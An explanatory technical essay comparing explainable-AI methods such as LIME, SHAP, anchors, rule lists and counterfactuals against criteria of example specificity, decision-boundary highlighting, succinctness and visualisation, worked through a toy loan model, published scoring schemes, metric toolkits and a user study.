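# Judging explanation methods against stated criteria: example specificity, decision boundaries, succinctness and visualisation

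## What explanation methods produce, and what the four criteria ask of them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine-learning research that tries to tell people why a model gave a particular output. An explanation method takes a model, and usually one input to that model, and returns an account of the model's behaviour for a person. Nobody can work out the reason for a decision by reading millions of parameters, yet lenders, insurers and hospitals apply such models to people who may want the reason for a refusal or a diagnosis. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act entitles those people to a clear and meaningful explanation under certain circumstances, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) note in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*.

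Depending on the method, an explanation can be a list of rules, a column of numbers, the record of an imaginary customer or a shaded photograph. Comparing such different outputs requires criteria (also called "desiderata" in the literature), which are properties that an explanation must have, stated before the comparison starts. Four of them are example specificity, boundary highlighting, succinctness and visualisation. A very small model is enough to show what each one requires.

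### A classifier and its boundary

*Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) defines a classifier as a function that maps instances to a finite number of classes, whether it is a decision tree, a random forest or a neural network. An instance is one set of values for the features. For example, a lender's model might have two features, income and debt, both in thousands. It approves a loan if income is at least 40 and debt is at most 20, or if income is at least 80, whatever the debt. It refuses all other applicants.

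The model refuses applicant A, who earns 38 and owes 10, and applicant B, who earns 60 and owes 30. To be approved, A would need to earn 2 more, and owing less would not help. B would need either to owe 10 less or to earn 20 more.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the output switches from one class to another. With income on the horizontal axis and debt on the vertical axis, the loan model's boundary is a staircase. It rises vertically at income 40 until debt reaches 20, runs horizontally to income 80, then rises vertically again. A is 2 to the left of the lower vertical segment. B is 10 above the horizontal segment and 20 to the left of the upper vertical segment. *Towards the Linear Algebra Based Taxonomy of XAI Explanations* (2023) formally defines the ε-decision boundary, for a chosen distance ε, as the set of all points whose ε-neighbourhood contains at least one point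 of each class. A is in this set when ε exceeds 2, and B is in it only when ε exceeds 10.

### The whole model or the single case

A holistic explanation covers the model's behaviour over all its inputs, and an example-specific explanation covers its output for one input. Most authors call these "global" and "local", though *CohEx*, by Meng, Liu and colleagues, also uses the term "holistic view". *CohEx* itself focuses on explanations for a group of cases, which fall between the two.

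Interest in explaining single cases is fairly old. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) complained that most methods could not explain why a model chose a label for a particular instance, and named decision trees as the only exception. Turner (2016) argues in *A Model Explanation System* that explaining one case is also much easier than explaining a model, and results from the same paper show that explanations of single predictions can leave out much of what the model does. Turner's method attaches one short threshold rule to each prediction. On a German credit data set, the rules for 99% of the test cases used either credit history or checking account status, but a version of the model restricted to those two features disagreed with the full one on 22.4% of the test cases.

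"Example-specific" is easy to confuse with "example-based", which describes an explanation's form, not its scope. An example-based explanation consists of a data point, such as a similar past case. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) survey these explanations in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*. If the lender shows A the file of an earlier applicant who closely resembled A, the explanation is both example-based and example-specific. Showing every refused applicant the same typical refusal is also example-based, but it is holistic. The 2023 survey counts prototypes as global, while *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) lists them as local because it uses the word for stored cases that resemble the one in question.

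### What the methods return

A global rule list describes the whole model as a series of if-then statements, and a decision tree arranges such tests as branches. Sometimes the model is already a tree. Otherwise the analyst fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) classifies both rules and such approximations as global explanations.

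LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, returns a few features with weights. The algorithm makes altered copies of the input, records the model's output on each, gives copies closer to the input more influence, and fits a sparse linear model to the results. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and LIME shows sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

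LIME and SHAP are both feature attributions, explanations that give each input feature a number for its share in the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, whose numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output. A feature's number is the change in the model's expected output when that feature is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time.

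An anchor is an if-then rule for one case. While its conditions hold, the model's output almost always stays the same, even when other features change. A tutorial by RBC Borealis, the research institute of a Canadian bank, uses the example of a model that classifies film reviews by tone. The model classifies "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor is the presence of both "not" and "bad". Of the altered sentences that contain both words, 95% are still classified as positive.

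A counterfactual is a changed version of the input that receives a different output, normally the closest one available. Writing $h$ for the model and $x$ for the input, Poché and colleagues define it as

$$CF(x) = \arg\min_{x' \,:\, h(x') \neq h(x)} dist(x, x'),$$

where the search for $x'$ may run over past cases only or over all possible inputs. To a customer it reads as advice, for instance that three fewer credit cards and an extra $5,000 of income would have secured the loan.

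A prototype is a data point that represents a class or a whole data set. Analysts mostly pick prototypes without using the model, so the prototypes describe the data more than the model. The choice matters because examples drawn at random "may not be helpful at all", according to *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021).

A saliency map explains one prediction of an image model by shading each pixel or region according to its contribution to that prediction. The viewer sees the shading over the original image. The comparison below omits saliency maps because the loan model does not take images as input.

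### Two refusals, five explanations

Some of these methods need a population as well as a model. Suppose applicants' incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and their debts evenly from 0 to 50, with no link between the two. The model then approves 36% of applicants, and the methods give the following explanations for A and B.

| Explanation | Applicant A (income 38, debt 10) | Applicant B (income 60, debt 30) |
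|---|---|---|
| Rule list | Income at least 80: approve. Otherwise, income at least 40 and debt at most 20: approve. Otherwise: refuse. | The same list |
| Global importance ranking | Income 38.4, debt 19.2 | The same ranking |
| SHAP | Income −0.48, debt +0.12 | Income −0.08, debt −0.28 |
| Anchor | Income below 40: refuse | Income below 80 and debt above 20: refuse |
| Counterfactual | Income 40: approve | Debt 20: approve (or income 80: approve) |

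The rule list is complete, and both applicants can work out from it how the rules apply to them. They have to do this themselves because the same line, "otherwise: refuse", applies to both and gives no further detail.

The ranking comes from permutation importance, which Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* describes as the rise in a model's error when a feature's values are shuffled. Shuffling incomes among the applicants changes 38.4% of the loan decisions and shuffling debts changes 19.2%, so income counts for exactly twice as much. This is correct for the population but misleading for B, who needs a smaller change in debt than in income to get a loan. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) warns of this error, the ecological fallacy of drawing conclusions about an individual from a summary of the group.

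SHAP correctly distinguishes the two applicants. For A, revealing the income first lowers the expected output from 0.36 to 0, and revealing the debt then changes nothing. Revealing the debt first raises the expected output to 0.60, because 60% of applicants earn at least 40, and revealing the income then lowers it to 0. Averaging the two orders gives −0.48 for income and +0.12 for debt. The same calculation for B makes debt the main cause, the reverse of the global ranking. But these figures don't show how far either applicant is from approval. A sees a large negative number for income and cannot tell whether the shortfall is 2 or 40.

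Only the counterfactual gives both applicants a point at which they would be approved, and that point can depend on how distance is measured. Measured in thousands, B's nearest approved point is the one with debt 20. Wachter and colleagues' 2017 formulation, as described by RBC Borealis, divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of its spread. In the assumed population, that deviation is 12.5 for debt and 25 for income, so both of B's routes have length 0.8 and neither approved point is nearer.

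### The four criteria

Example specificity is the degree to which an explanation states what mattered in this case but not in others with the same output. The rule list and the ranking do badly on it because A and B receive identical text. The other three explanations tell the applicants apart. The last part of the definition matters because an explanation can be precise about one applicant and still apply to another. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), which scores explanations of image classifications, requires precise and non-generic details about the sample under "specificity" and judges each sample on its own. By that standard, "your income of 38 is below 80" would do rather well, because it is exact and about A. But it doesn't distinguish A from B, whose income is also below 80.

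Boundary highlighting means showing which changes to the input would change the decision, and how large they must be. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) make a useful distinction between explanations that identify the attributes a model used and explanations that convey how it used them. Importance statistics and saliency maps are of the first kind, and SHAP's figures for A and B seem to be as well. An explanation is of the second kind if it includes information about decision boundaries, so that a person can find out how far an attribute would have to move to change the decision.

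*Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues, 2020) uses a refused mortgage to argue for the importance of the boundary. The customer may not care that a better credit score would have lowered the estimated probability of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but very likely does care what would have changed the bank's decision. The paper also argues that explanations of classifiers should depend only on the boundary, and that LIME and SHAP fail this test because they sample around the input instead of around the boundary. The loan model supports this criticism in one respect, since a sample that stays within 10 of B contains only refusals, and a line fitted to it is flat.

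Anchors are a borderline case. *Anchors*, the paper that introduced them, counts their clear boundaries as a merit, but these are the boundaries of the rule, which may differ from the model's decision boundary. A's anchor guarantees refusal below an income of 40 and guarantees nothing above it. For example, an applicant with an income of 38 and a debt of 30 fits the same anchor, but would still get a refusal if their income rose to 41.

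Succinctness is how little a person must read or hold in mind to use the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote it into LIME's objective. For an input $x$, the algorithm looks for the explanation

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where $G$ is the family of permitted simple models, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the simple model $g$ imitates the real model $f$ in the neighbourhood $\pi_x$ of the input, and $\Omega$ measures the complexity of $g$, for example the number of non-zero weights or the depth of a tree. Their reason is that no user can be expected to follow hundreds or thousands of contributing features, even with every weight open to inspection. With two features nearly everything is short, so the loan model flatters the rule list; Turner's credit data had 48 features after encoding.

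An explanation can also be short because it leaves out conditions. "Income 40: approve" omits the condition that A's debt must stay at or below 20. If A reaches an income of 40 but the debt has grown to 25, the model refuses the loan again. The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose include such conditions, but their sample card for a loan applicant takes four paragraphs to do so.

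To meet the visualisation criterion, an explanation must be something a person can read from a picture. The staircase meets it easily because the model has only two features, so one drawing can show the whole model, both applicants and their distances from approval. For larger models, the decision-surface plots in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) vary two selected features of one data point and hold the others fixed, which gives a two-dimensional slice of the feature space. According to the same paper, counterfactuals are mostly presented as sentences, so designers seldom draw the type of explanation that is most explicit about the decision boundary.

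No published text seems to state these four criteria together, but they appear separately and under other names. Succinctness is called "conciseness" in one list and "sparsity" (few changed features) in another, and dependence on the decision boundary is one of three requirements in Vlassopoulos's paper.

### Faithfulness

An explanation can meet all four criteria and be false. Suppose the lender tells B, "Raise your income to 65 and we will approve the loan," but the model refuses B at 65 just as it did at 60. The advice is specific to B, states what to change and by how much, fits on one line, and could be shown as an arrow on a chart. An explanation is faithful if its content agrees with what the model does, and an unfaithful explanation is useless even if it meets the other four criteria. It may even do harm, since B is more likely to act on advice that is personal, exact and short.

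It is usually impossible for an explanation to be completely faithful without being a full description of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore require only local fidelity, meaning that the explanation matches the model's behaviour near the instance being explained. Some methods make this easier to check than others. A counterfactual can be checked by running the model once at the new point. Anchors and decision trees have what *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) calls explicitly scoped rules, which define a region so that anyone can see whether a given case lies in it. LIME and SHAP are, as *Methods Overview* puts it, a kind of model on top of the model, and perhaps less suitable for justifying a high-stakes decision.

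Faithfulness, in the sense used here, requires an explanation to agree with a system's observable behaviour, but not with its inner process. Sheh and Monteath's case against making faithfulness a strict condition applies only to agreement with the inner process. They imagine a service robot whose owner asks about a surprising action, and they think it may be better to give the owner an explanation that is easy to accept than one that is true, as long as it plausibly accounts for the robot's behaviour wherever the owner is likely to observe it.

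An explanation can be correct and still mislead its reader. Günther and colleagues describe an applicant aged 32, with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000, whom a bank advises to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that saving more than the required amount does no harm, and that the advice will still apply when she is two years older. Both assumptions depend on the shape of the decision boundary, which she cannot see. The paper shows a random forest's boundary where moving further in the recommended direction puts the person back in the refused class. The counterfactual is still accurate, since the model does approve the one point it recommends. In the loan model, B could pay off 15 instead of 10 and still get the loan, but B could not learn this from the counterfactual.

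## Scoring methods on a written list of criteria

The simplest way to use criteria is to list them, score every explanation method on each one and compare the results. The main argument for doing this is that researchers who choose a test after building a method may, even in good faith, choose one that the method passes, or publish only the most convincing examples. A list fixed in advance makes this harder and leaves a visible blank for any property that nobody checked.

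In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers that each introduced an explanation method, drawn from twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found that many criteria went unmeasured. A third of the papers offered only examples that looked reasonable. Another 73 measured one property, often "coherence", the agreement of an explanation with what people already believe. Coherence is a poor property to measure alone, because a correct explanation of a model that has learned nonsense will look like nonsense and get a low score.

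### Three lists and the four criteria

Such lists predate the methods people now apply them to. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, set out nine requirements for expert systems, programs that gave advice from hand-written knowledge. They put fidelity first, meaning that an explanation has to come from the same knowledge the program uses to solve the problem, because text that a programmer wrote beforehand goes out of date as the program changes. Several of the other requirements concern conversation, such as answering follow-up questions and adjusting to what the user knows.

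Sokol and Flach (2019) proposed in *Explainability Fact Sheets* that every method come with a sheet of 36 entries covering its function, operation, usability, safety and validation. They wanted the sheet to describe the software as well as the algorithm, since an implementation can lack properties that the theory guarantees. Nauta and colleagues reduced the literature's many terms to twelve properties, the "Co-12": correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity, covariate complexity, compactness, composition, confidence, context, coherence and controllability.

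None of the three lists contains all four of the criteria from the previous section.

| Criterion | Expert systems (1991) | Fact sheets (2019) | Co-12 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example specificity | Partly, under "sensitivity" to the user and the situation | Only as a label: local, cohort or global | Absent |
| Boundary highlighting | Absent | Partly, under "actionability", and again as a safety risk | Partly, under "contrastivity" |
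| Succinctness | Absent | "Parsimony" | "Compactness" |
| Visualisation | Absent (all explanations are text) | Only as a label for the medium | Partly, under "composition" |

Of the four criteria, succinctness fares best on these lists and example specificity worst, and some entries even conflict with it. The fact sheet's usability entries include "completeness", meaning how well an explanation carries over to other cases, which can be measured as the share of instances to which the explanation applies. In the loan model, A's anchor ("income below 40: refuse") applies to 40% of applicants and B's applies to 48%, so B's is more complete, but it is also less specific to B. In the Co-12, contrastivity requires the explanation of a refusal to differ from the explanation of an approval. Since the model refused both A and B, a lender could send them identical letters and still meet this requirement.

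On Sokol and Flach's fact sheet, revealing the decision boundary helps with actionability but can conflict with safety. Under actionability, they favour explanations that guide a person towards the desired outcome. Under safety, they warn that a counterfactual for a rule-based model is likely to leak the model's exact thresholds, which could help someone copy or game it. One of their remedies is vaguer advice, such as "slightly more", but for A this would hide the exact threshold, which is the only useful number.

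In the Co-12, visualisation falls under composition, which covers the format of an explanation. To test composition without human subjects, the main method Nauta and colleagues found is to check how realistic a generated explanation looks next to real samples. A generated photograph could easily pass this test and still be impossible to interpret.

A study can adopt a published list without using all of it. *EXCODER* (2026), a study of time-series classifiers, adopts the Co-12 and lists five of its properties as covered: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence. It leaves out contrastivity, compactness and composition, the three properties closest to the four criteria, though the published list makes this omission easy to see.

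### Ten methods scored for the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) scored ten methods that appear often in surveys of the field. They rated each method on seven properties, from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully present). ChatGPT 4o drafted the scores, and the researchers then checked them against published studies and changed every one. They did not run any of the methods themselves, and they describe the scores as meaningful only relative to the other methods in the set.

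Half of their results are below. The trees are surrogates, and DiCE is a program that generates counterfactuals.

| Property | Trees | LIME | SHAP | Anchors | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes no irrelevant features | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Omits no relevant features | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Completeness | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Stability | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Resistance to manipulation | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
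| Sparsity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Level of detail | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Trees give very detailed explanations, but small changes in the data can alter them completely. LIME scores no higher than 3, mainly because its random sampling makes the results vary. SHAP's scores are all 3 or higher, but the top ones apply to exact SHAP values, and the authors note that the faster approximations can be less faithful.

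To turn the scores into a ranking, the authors decided which properties each article of the Act requires and how strictly. A mandatory property has weight $\lambda = 1$, a preferable one 0.75 and a partial one 0.5. The properties form three groups: faithfulness (the first three rows), robustness (the next two) and complexity (the last two). A method's total for an article is the average over the groups of

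$$w = \frac{\sum_s \lambda_s \cdot \text{score}_s}{\sum_s \lambda_s},$$

where $s$ runs over the required properties in the group and each score has first been divided by 5.

For Article 86, the right to an explanation, the authors treat stability, sparsity and the first two rows as mandatory, and resistance to manipulation as partial. Anchors gets $(4+3)/2 = 3.5$ for faithfulness, $(1 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3)/1.5 = 1.67$ for robustness and 5 for complexity. Divided by 5, these scores average 0.68. SHAP gets 0.80, surrogate trees 0.46 and LIME 0.40.

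So Anchors ranks second overall, although it has the lowest possible score on stability, which the paper describes as mandatory. The published top three has RuleSHAP, a rule-extraction method guided by SHAP values, in third place with 0.67, but the contrastive methods DiCE and CEM also score 0.67 by the same formula.

The authors tested the ranking by raising and lowering the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the order of the methods did not change. They did not vary the scores, which seem to matter more. If Anchors had scored 4 for sparsity instead of 5, it would have fallen from second place to fifth.

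The totals also look more precise than they are. The authors suggest reading them as a percentage of alignment with the law. But dividing by 5 turns a score of 1 into 0.2, so a method with none of the required properties would count as 20% aligned.

Of the four criteria, only succinctness, scored as sparsity, directly affects these totals. Before scoring, the authors filter methods by whether they explain one case or the whole model. DiCE gets no credit for showing where the decision would change. Visualisation counts only as a drawback, because partial dependence plots, which draw the model's average output against one feature at a time, lose marks for sparsity when a user needs so many of them.

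### Five methods scored for a bank

Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, scored five kinds of explanation for a system that automatically blocks suspicious card payments. The system is a representative profile, and the authors generated no explanations from it. They took the scores, again from 1 to 5, from the literature and expert judgement, and combined them into one number for each of three groups of people:

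$$C = 0.6 \cdot \text{auditability} + 0.4 \cdot \text{traceability}$$

$$U = 0.6 \cdot \text{comprehensibility} + 0.4 \cdot \text{actionability}$$

$$D = 0.5 \cdot \text{fidelity} + 0.4 \cdot \text{debuggability} + 0.1 \cdot \text{efficiency}$$

$C$ is the score for compliance officers, $U$ for users and $D$ for developers. SHAP's seven scores, in the order of the formulas, are 3, 4, 3, 3, 5, 5 and 4. This gives $C = 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.4$, $U = 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.0$ and $D = 2.5 + 2.0 + 0.4 = 4.9$. The paper prints 4.70 for $D$, which is an arithmetic error. Counterfactuals get 2.4, 5.0 and 3.5, and a set of rules extracted from the model gets 5.0, 2.6 and 3.8.

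Each of the three is best for somebody, so an overall winner depends on how much each group counts. If the weights $w_C$, $w_U$ and $w_D$ add up to 1, SHAP's lead over counterfactuals is

$$w_C - 2w_U + 1.4w_D.$$

With equal weights for users, compliance officers and developers, SHAP scores 3.77 and counterfactuals score 3.63. If compliance officers and developers split the remaining weight equally, counterfactuals score higher once the users' weight exceeds 0.375. A bank could therefore reverse the ranking by raising the users' weight from 0.33 to 0.4, with no new evidence about either method.

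Mestre and colleagues multiplied $C$ by 1.15 and $U$ by 1.10, because a system that blocks payments automatically needs to be more accountable, and capped the results at 5. They then gave compliance officers and users weights of 0.4 each and developers 0.2. The cap partly defeats the purpose of emphasising users' needs, because it removes the difference between the two methods that suit users best. Counterfactuals already scored 5.0 for users and could not gain, while prototypes rose from 4.6 to 5.0.

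Extracted rules have the highest final total at 3.90, followed by SHAP at 3.82 (3.86 without the slip) and counterfactuals at 3.80. The authors then divide each total by a cost, defined as 1 over the method's efficiency score. This puts SHAP first and extracted rules last. It also counts efficiency twice, since efficiency is already part of $D$.

The authors note that their earlier study on predicting which employees will leave led to very similar recommendations, and they take this as preliminary evidence that the approach generalises. This evidence is weak because both studies use the same formulas and multipliers and largely the same scores, so their recommendations could hardly have differed much.

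### Adding scores up or setting minimums

A total score lets a method make up for a weakness in one property with a strength in another. Sometimes that is reasonable, since a reader may accept a slightly longer explanation if it is more accurate. But if the lender's false advice to B to raise their income to 65 scored 5 on each of the four criteria and 1 on faithfulness, it would average 4.2 out of 5 despite being worthless.

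Another problem is that the scores are only ranks. Averaging them treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 1 to 2, which nobody has shown. Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are ordinal, but defend adding them up as a way to compare methods.

The alternative is to set a minimum score for each essential property and reject any method that falls below it. With the AI Act scores, a minimum of 2 on the properties that Article 86 makes mandatory would eliminate Anchors, LIME, surrogate trees, CEM and DiCE, all because of their stability scores. A minimum of 3 would leave only SHAP and RuleSHAP. This is much harsher than the published ranking. The weakness of minimums is that a single doubtful score can exclude a method altogether, and here that would exclude every method that tells an applicant what to change.

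The stability scores are doubtful. Sovrano and colleagues define stability as giving similar explanations for similar inputs, but they mark Anchors and DiCE down because repeated runs on the same input can give different results. The Co-12 treats these as two properties, continuity and consistency. The distinction matters because a lender can often correct poor consistency by fixing the random seed, which makes the program repeat the same random choices, but this does not improve continuity.

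Both scorings set minimum requirements where a total alone would give an absurd answer. Sovrano and colleagues exclude methods that explain only single cases from the ranking for the Act's technical documentation, which has to cover the whole model. Mestre and colleagues rule out extracted rules for live payments, despite their highest total, because the system has only 200 milliseconds to respond. They don't pick a single winner either, but recommend SHAP for every transaction, counterfactuals for disputed ones and a weekly set of extracted rules for auditors. A reader could reach the same recommendations from the three separate scores, without a total.

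It seems best to require a minimum level of faithfulness and the right scope, and to report scores on the other criteria side by side. Someone choosing a method for loan applicants can then give more weight to the decision boundary criterion, and an auditor can ignore it.

### Judged scores and computed scores

Both sets of scores can be criticised because they rest on judgement rather than measurement. The two papers appeared in the same year and use the same scale, yet Mestre and colleagues give LIME 4 for fidelity, while Sovrano and colleagues give it 2 on all three of their faithfulness properties. The papers scored different sets of methods, which may explain some of the gap, but SHAP gets the top score in both.

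Defenders of lists can reply that written judgements, unlike unwritten preferences for one method over another, can at least be checked and corrected. The confusion about stability is visible only because Sovrano and colleagues printed the reasons for their scores.

Several software toolkits compute scores automatically. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compares such toolkits, the largest of which is Quantus, with 27 metrics. Nine of them measure faithfulness and three measure complexity, which is close to succinctness. None of its categories covers example specificity or the decision boundary. Quantus also accepts only explanations with one number per feature, so it can't score anchors, rule lists or counterfactuals.

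Pereira and colleagues used Quantus to test LIME, Feature Ablation and Kernel SHAP (an approximation of SHAP that works with any model) on 32 data sets. Feature Ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and records how much the output changes. They trained three types of model on each data set, then explained up to five cases per class that all three models got right and up to five that all three got wrong.

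Their results for robustness contradict the judged scores, which rated SHAP as more stable (4) than LIME (1). To measure robustness, they altered each input slightly, 20 times, and recorded how much the explanation changed. On cases that the models got right, the average change was 0.12 to 0.45 for LIME and 0.99 to 1.40 for Kernel SHAP, depending on the models' accuracy, so LIME was far steadier.

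This doesn't prove the judges wrong, since Sovrano and colleagues had exact SHAP values in mind, whereas Kernel SHAP estimated them here from 200 samples. LIME's stability may not be worth much either, because an explanation can be very stable while barely depending on the model, and LIME did worst on one of the two tests of faithfulness.

Computed scores also shift with the model and the data. Pereira and colleagues sorted their results into ten bands by the accuracy of the models. On cases that the models got right, LIME was steadier than Feature Ablation in five bands and less steady in the other five. Complexity depends heavily on the data set. The metric takes each feature's share $p_i$ of the total attribution and computes the entropy

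$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

which is 0 if one feature has everything and $\ln d$ if all $d$ features have equal shares. In the loan model, SHAP divides A's refusal 80 to 20 between income and debt, so $H = 0.50$ out of a possible 0.69. The data sets in the study had between 4 and 1,776 features, so the maximum ranged from 1.4 to 7.5, and the measured complexity had a correlation of 0.71 with the number of features. A complexity of 3 therefore means little until one knows which data set it came from. The order of the methods was more dependable, with Feature Ablation giving the simplest explanations on average in every band and Kernel SHAP the most complex.

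The most serious difficulty is that two metrics for the same property can disagree. Pereira and colleagues measured faithfulness in two ways. The Faithfulness Estimate alters features and checks whether altering those with the largest attributions changes the output most. Its scores range from −1 to 1. On cases the models got right, Feature Ablation averaged between 0.81 and 0.94, Kernel SHAP between 0.28 and 0.57, and LIME between −0.08 and 0.28. Selectivity removes features in order of importance and tracks the output. On that metric, the three methods' averages never differed by more than about 0.04. Pereira and colleagues suspect that Feature Ablation did so well on the Faithfulness Estimate because the two work in almost the same way.

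This weakens the main argument for lists. A researcher who accepts faithfulness as a fixed criterion can still choose the faithfulness metric that most resembles the new method. A list can prevent this only if it specifies the metrics and their settings in advance, as well as the properties.

The name of a metric can mislead. *XAI_EVALS* (Seth, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit with its own "faithfulness" score, which multiplies the size of each attribution by the change in output when that feature changes, and averages the products. Doubling every attribution doubles the score without making the explanation more accurate. The toolkit's "monotonicity" score is supposed to check that attributions move in the same direction as the output, but the published formula only counts how often neighbouring features have attributions of the same sign. SHAP's attributions for A (−0.48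 and +0.12) would score 0 and those for B (−0.08 and −0.28) would score 1, although both sets are correct. With more than two features, the score would also depend on the order of the columns in the spreadsheet.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist, without scores, for studies that use feature attributions. It requires researchers to state the assumptions behind the numbers. They trace much of the disagreement between methods to five choices that users rarely see, including the reference (the input or population with which a method compares the case) and how the method defines the absence of a feature. They argue that every attribution method involves such choices, so it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct until the choices are known.

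In the loan model, the SHAP values for B's refusal depend on the reference. The earlier figures, which make debt the main cause, compare B with the whole population of applicants. If the lender instead compares B with one ideal applicant, who earns 100 and owes nothing, the calculation gives −0.5 for income and −0.5 for debt. Both sets of values are correct, but B can't interpret either without knowing the reference.

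## Testing what people can do with an explanation

Explanations exist for people, so a criterion arguably matters only if meeting it helps someone predict what the model will do, make a better decision or correct a mistake. On this view, researchers should compare explanation methods by showing people each method's explanations, giving them a task and counting their correct answers.

Unlike Quantus, tests with users can score anchors and counterfactuals as well as attributions, because a person can read any of these and then predict what the model will do next. The results are also in a single unit, such as percentage points of accuracy, so nobody has to weigh sparsity against stability. Some criteria are based on assumptions about readers. Succinctness, for example, assumes a limit to how much people can follow, and only tests with users can show where that limit is.

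### Predicting what the model will do

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its output on new inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used two tests to measure how much explanations improve these predictions.

In the forward test, participants study 16 inputs with their true labels and the model's outputs, then predict the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then study the same 16 inputs with explanations added and predict the outputs for the same new inputs again. They can't look at the studied inputs while predicting.

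In the counterfactual test, participants see an input, its true label, the model's output and an altered version of the input, and predict the output for the altered version. They do this once without an explanation and once with an explanation of the original output. In the loan model, a participant might see that B was refused and have to predict the decision if B earned 70 and owed 15. The counterfactual explanation ("debt 20: approve") points to approval, which is the right answer. SHAP's figures show that debt mattered most, but not whether owing 15 less is enough.

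Hase and Bansal added four controls to stop participants from scoring well for the wrong reasons:

- In the forward test, the test inputs are never the explained inputs. LIME, for example, displays the model's predicted probability, which would give the answer away.
- The first round of predictions, made after the same examples without explanations, serves as a baseline.
- The model is right on half of the inputs and wrong on the other half, so participants gain nothing by guessing the true label.
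- Participants must answer every item. If they could skip items, A's anchor ("income below 40: refuse") would give perfect accuracy on the 40% of applicants it covers, and its silence about the rest would cost nothing.

The baseline is imperfect because nobody took the test twice without explanations. Seeing the same items a second time may account for part of any improvement.

The study covered five methods: LIME, Anchors, Decision Boundary, Prototype and Composite. Decision Boundary makes 10,000 altered copies of an input, keeps those that receive the other output and picks the one with the fewest changes. It then shows the route to that copy one change at a time, with the model's score at each step. Prototype is a neural network that classifies inputs by their similarity to stored examples and shows the closest one. Because it explains its own outputs, the participants who used it were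 predicting a different model from everyone else. Composite combines the other four kinds of explanation.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted whether a model would classify a film review as positive, and others predicted whether a model would classify a person's income as above $50,000. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both data sets.

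| | Film reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
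| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Of the twenty changes, only LIME's on the income data and Prototype's on the counterfactual test are statistically significant. Both are doubtful, because twenty comparisons at the 5% level would produce about one significant result by chance even if no explanation helped. Neither would remain significant after a standard correction for the number of comparisons.

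The study doesn't show that the other methods fail, either. It had 39 completed or partly completed tests for ten combinations of method and data set, or about four per combination. Decision Boundary's effect on the counterfactual test could be anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 14. Halving the width of these intervals would take roughly four times as much data.

A poor result for Decision Boundary would also be weak evidence against boundary highlighting as a criterion, because a test of a whole method can't separate the criterion from the way the method meets it. One review in the study called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", and the model classified it as positive. In the altered version, "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human events" became "devoid events", and the output switched to negative. Decision Boundary gave a different negative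 version, in which the film was "sappy" and "unique with human events". This shows a point across the boundary, but a reader can't tell whether the two altered sentences are alike in the respects that affect the model's output. This kind of explanation might work much better on tabular data, where "debt 20" has an obvious relation to "debt 15".

Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". On the income data, LIME had the highest average rating (5.36) and the largest gain in accuracy. Composite came second in the ratings, at 5.10, but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. On the film reviews, LIME again had the highest rating but improved accuracy by only 1 point.

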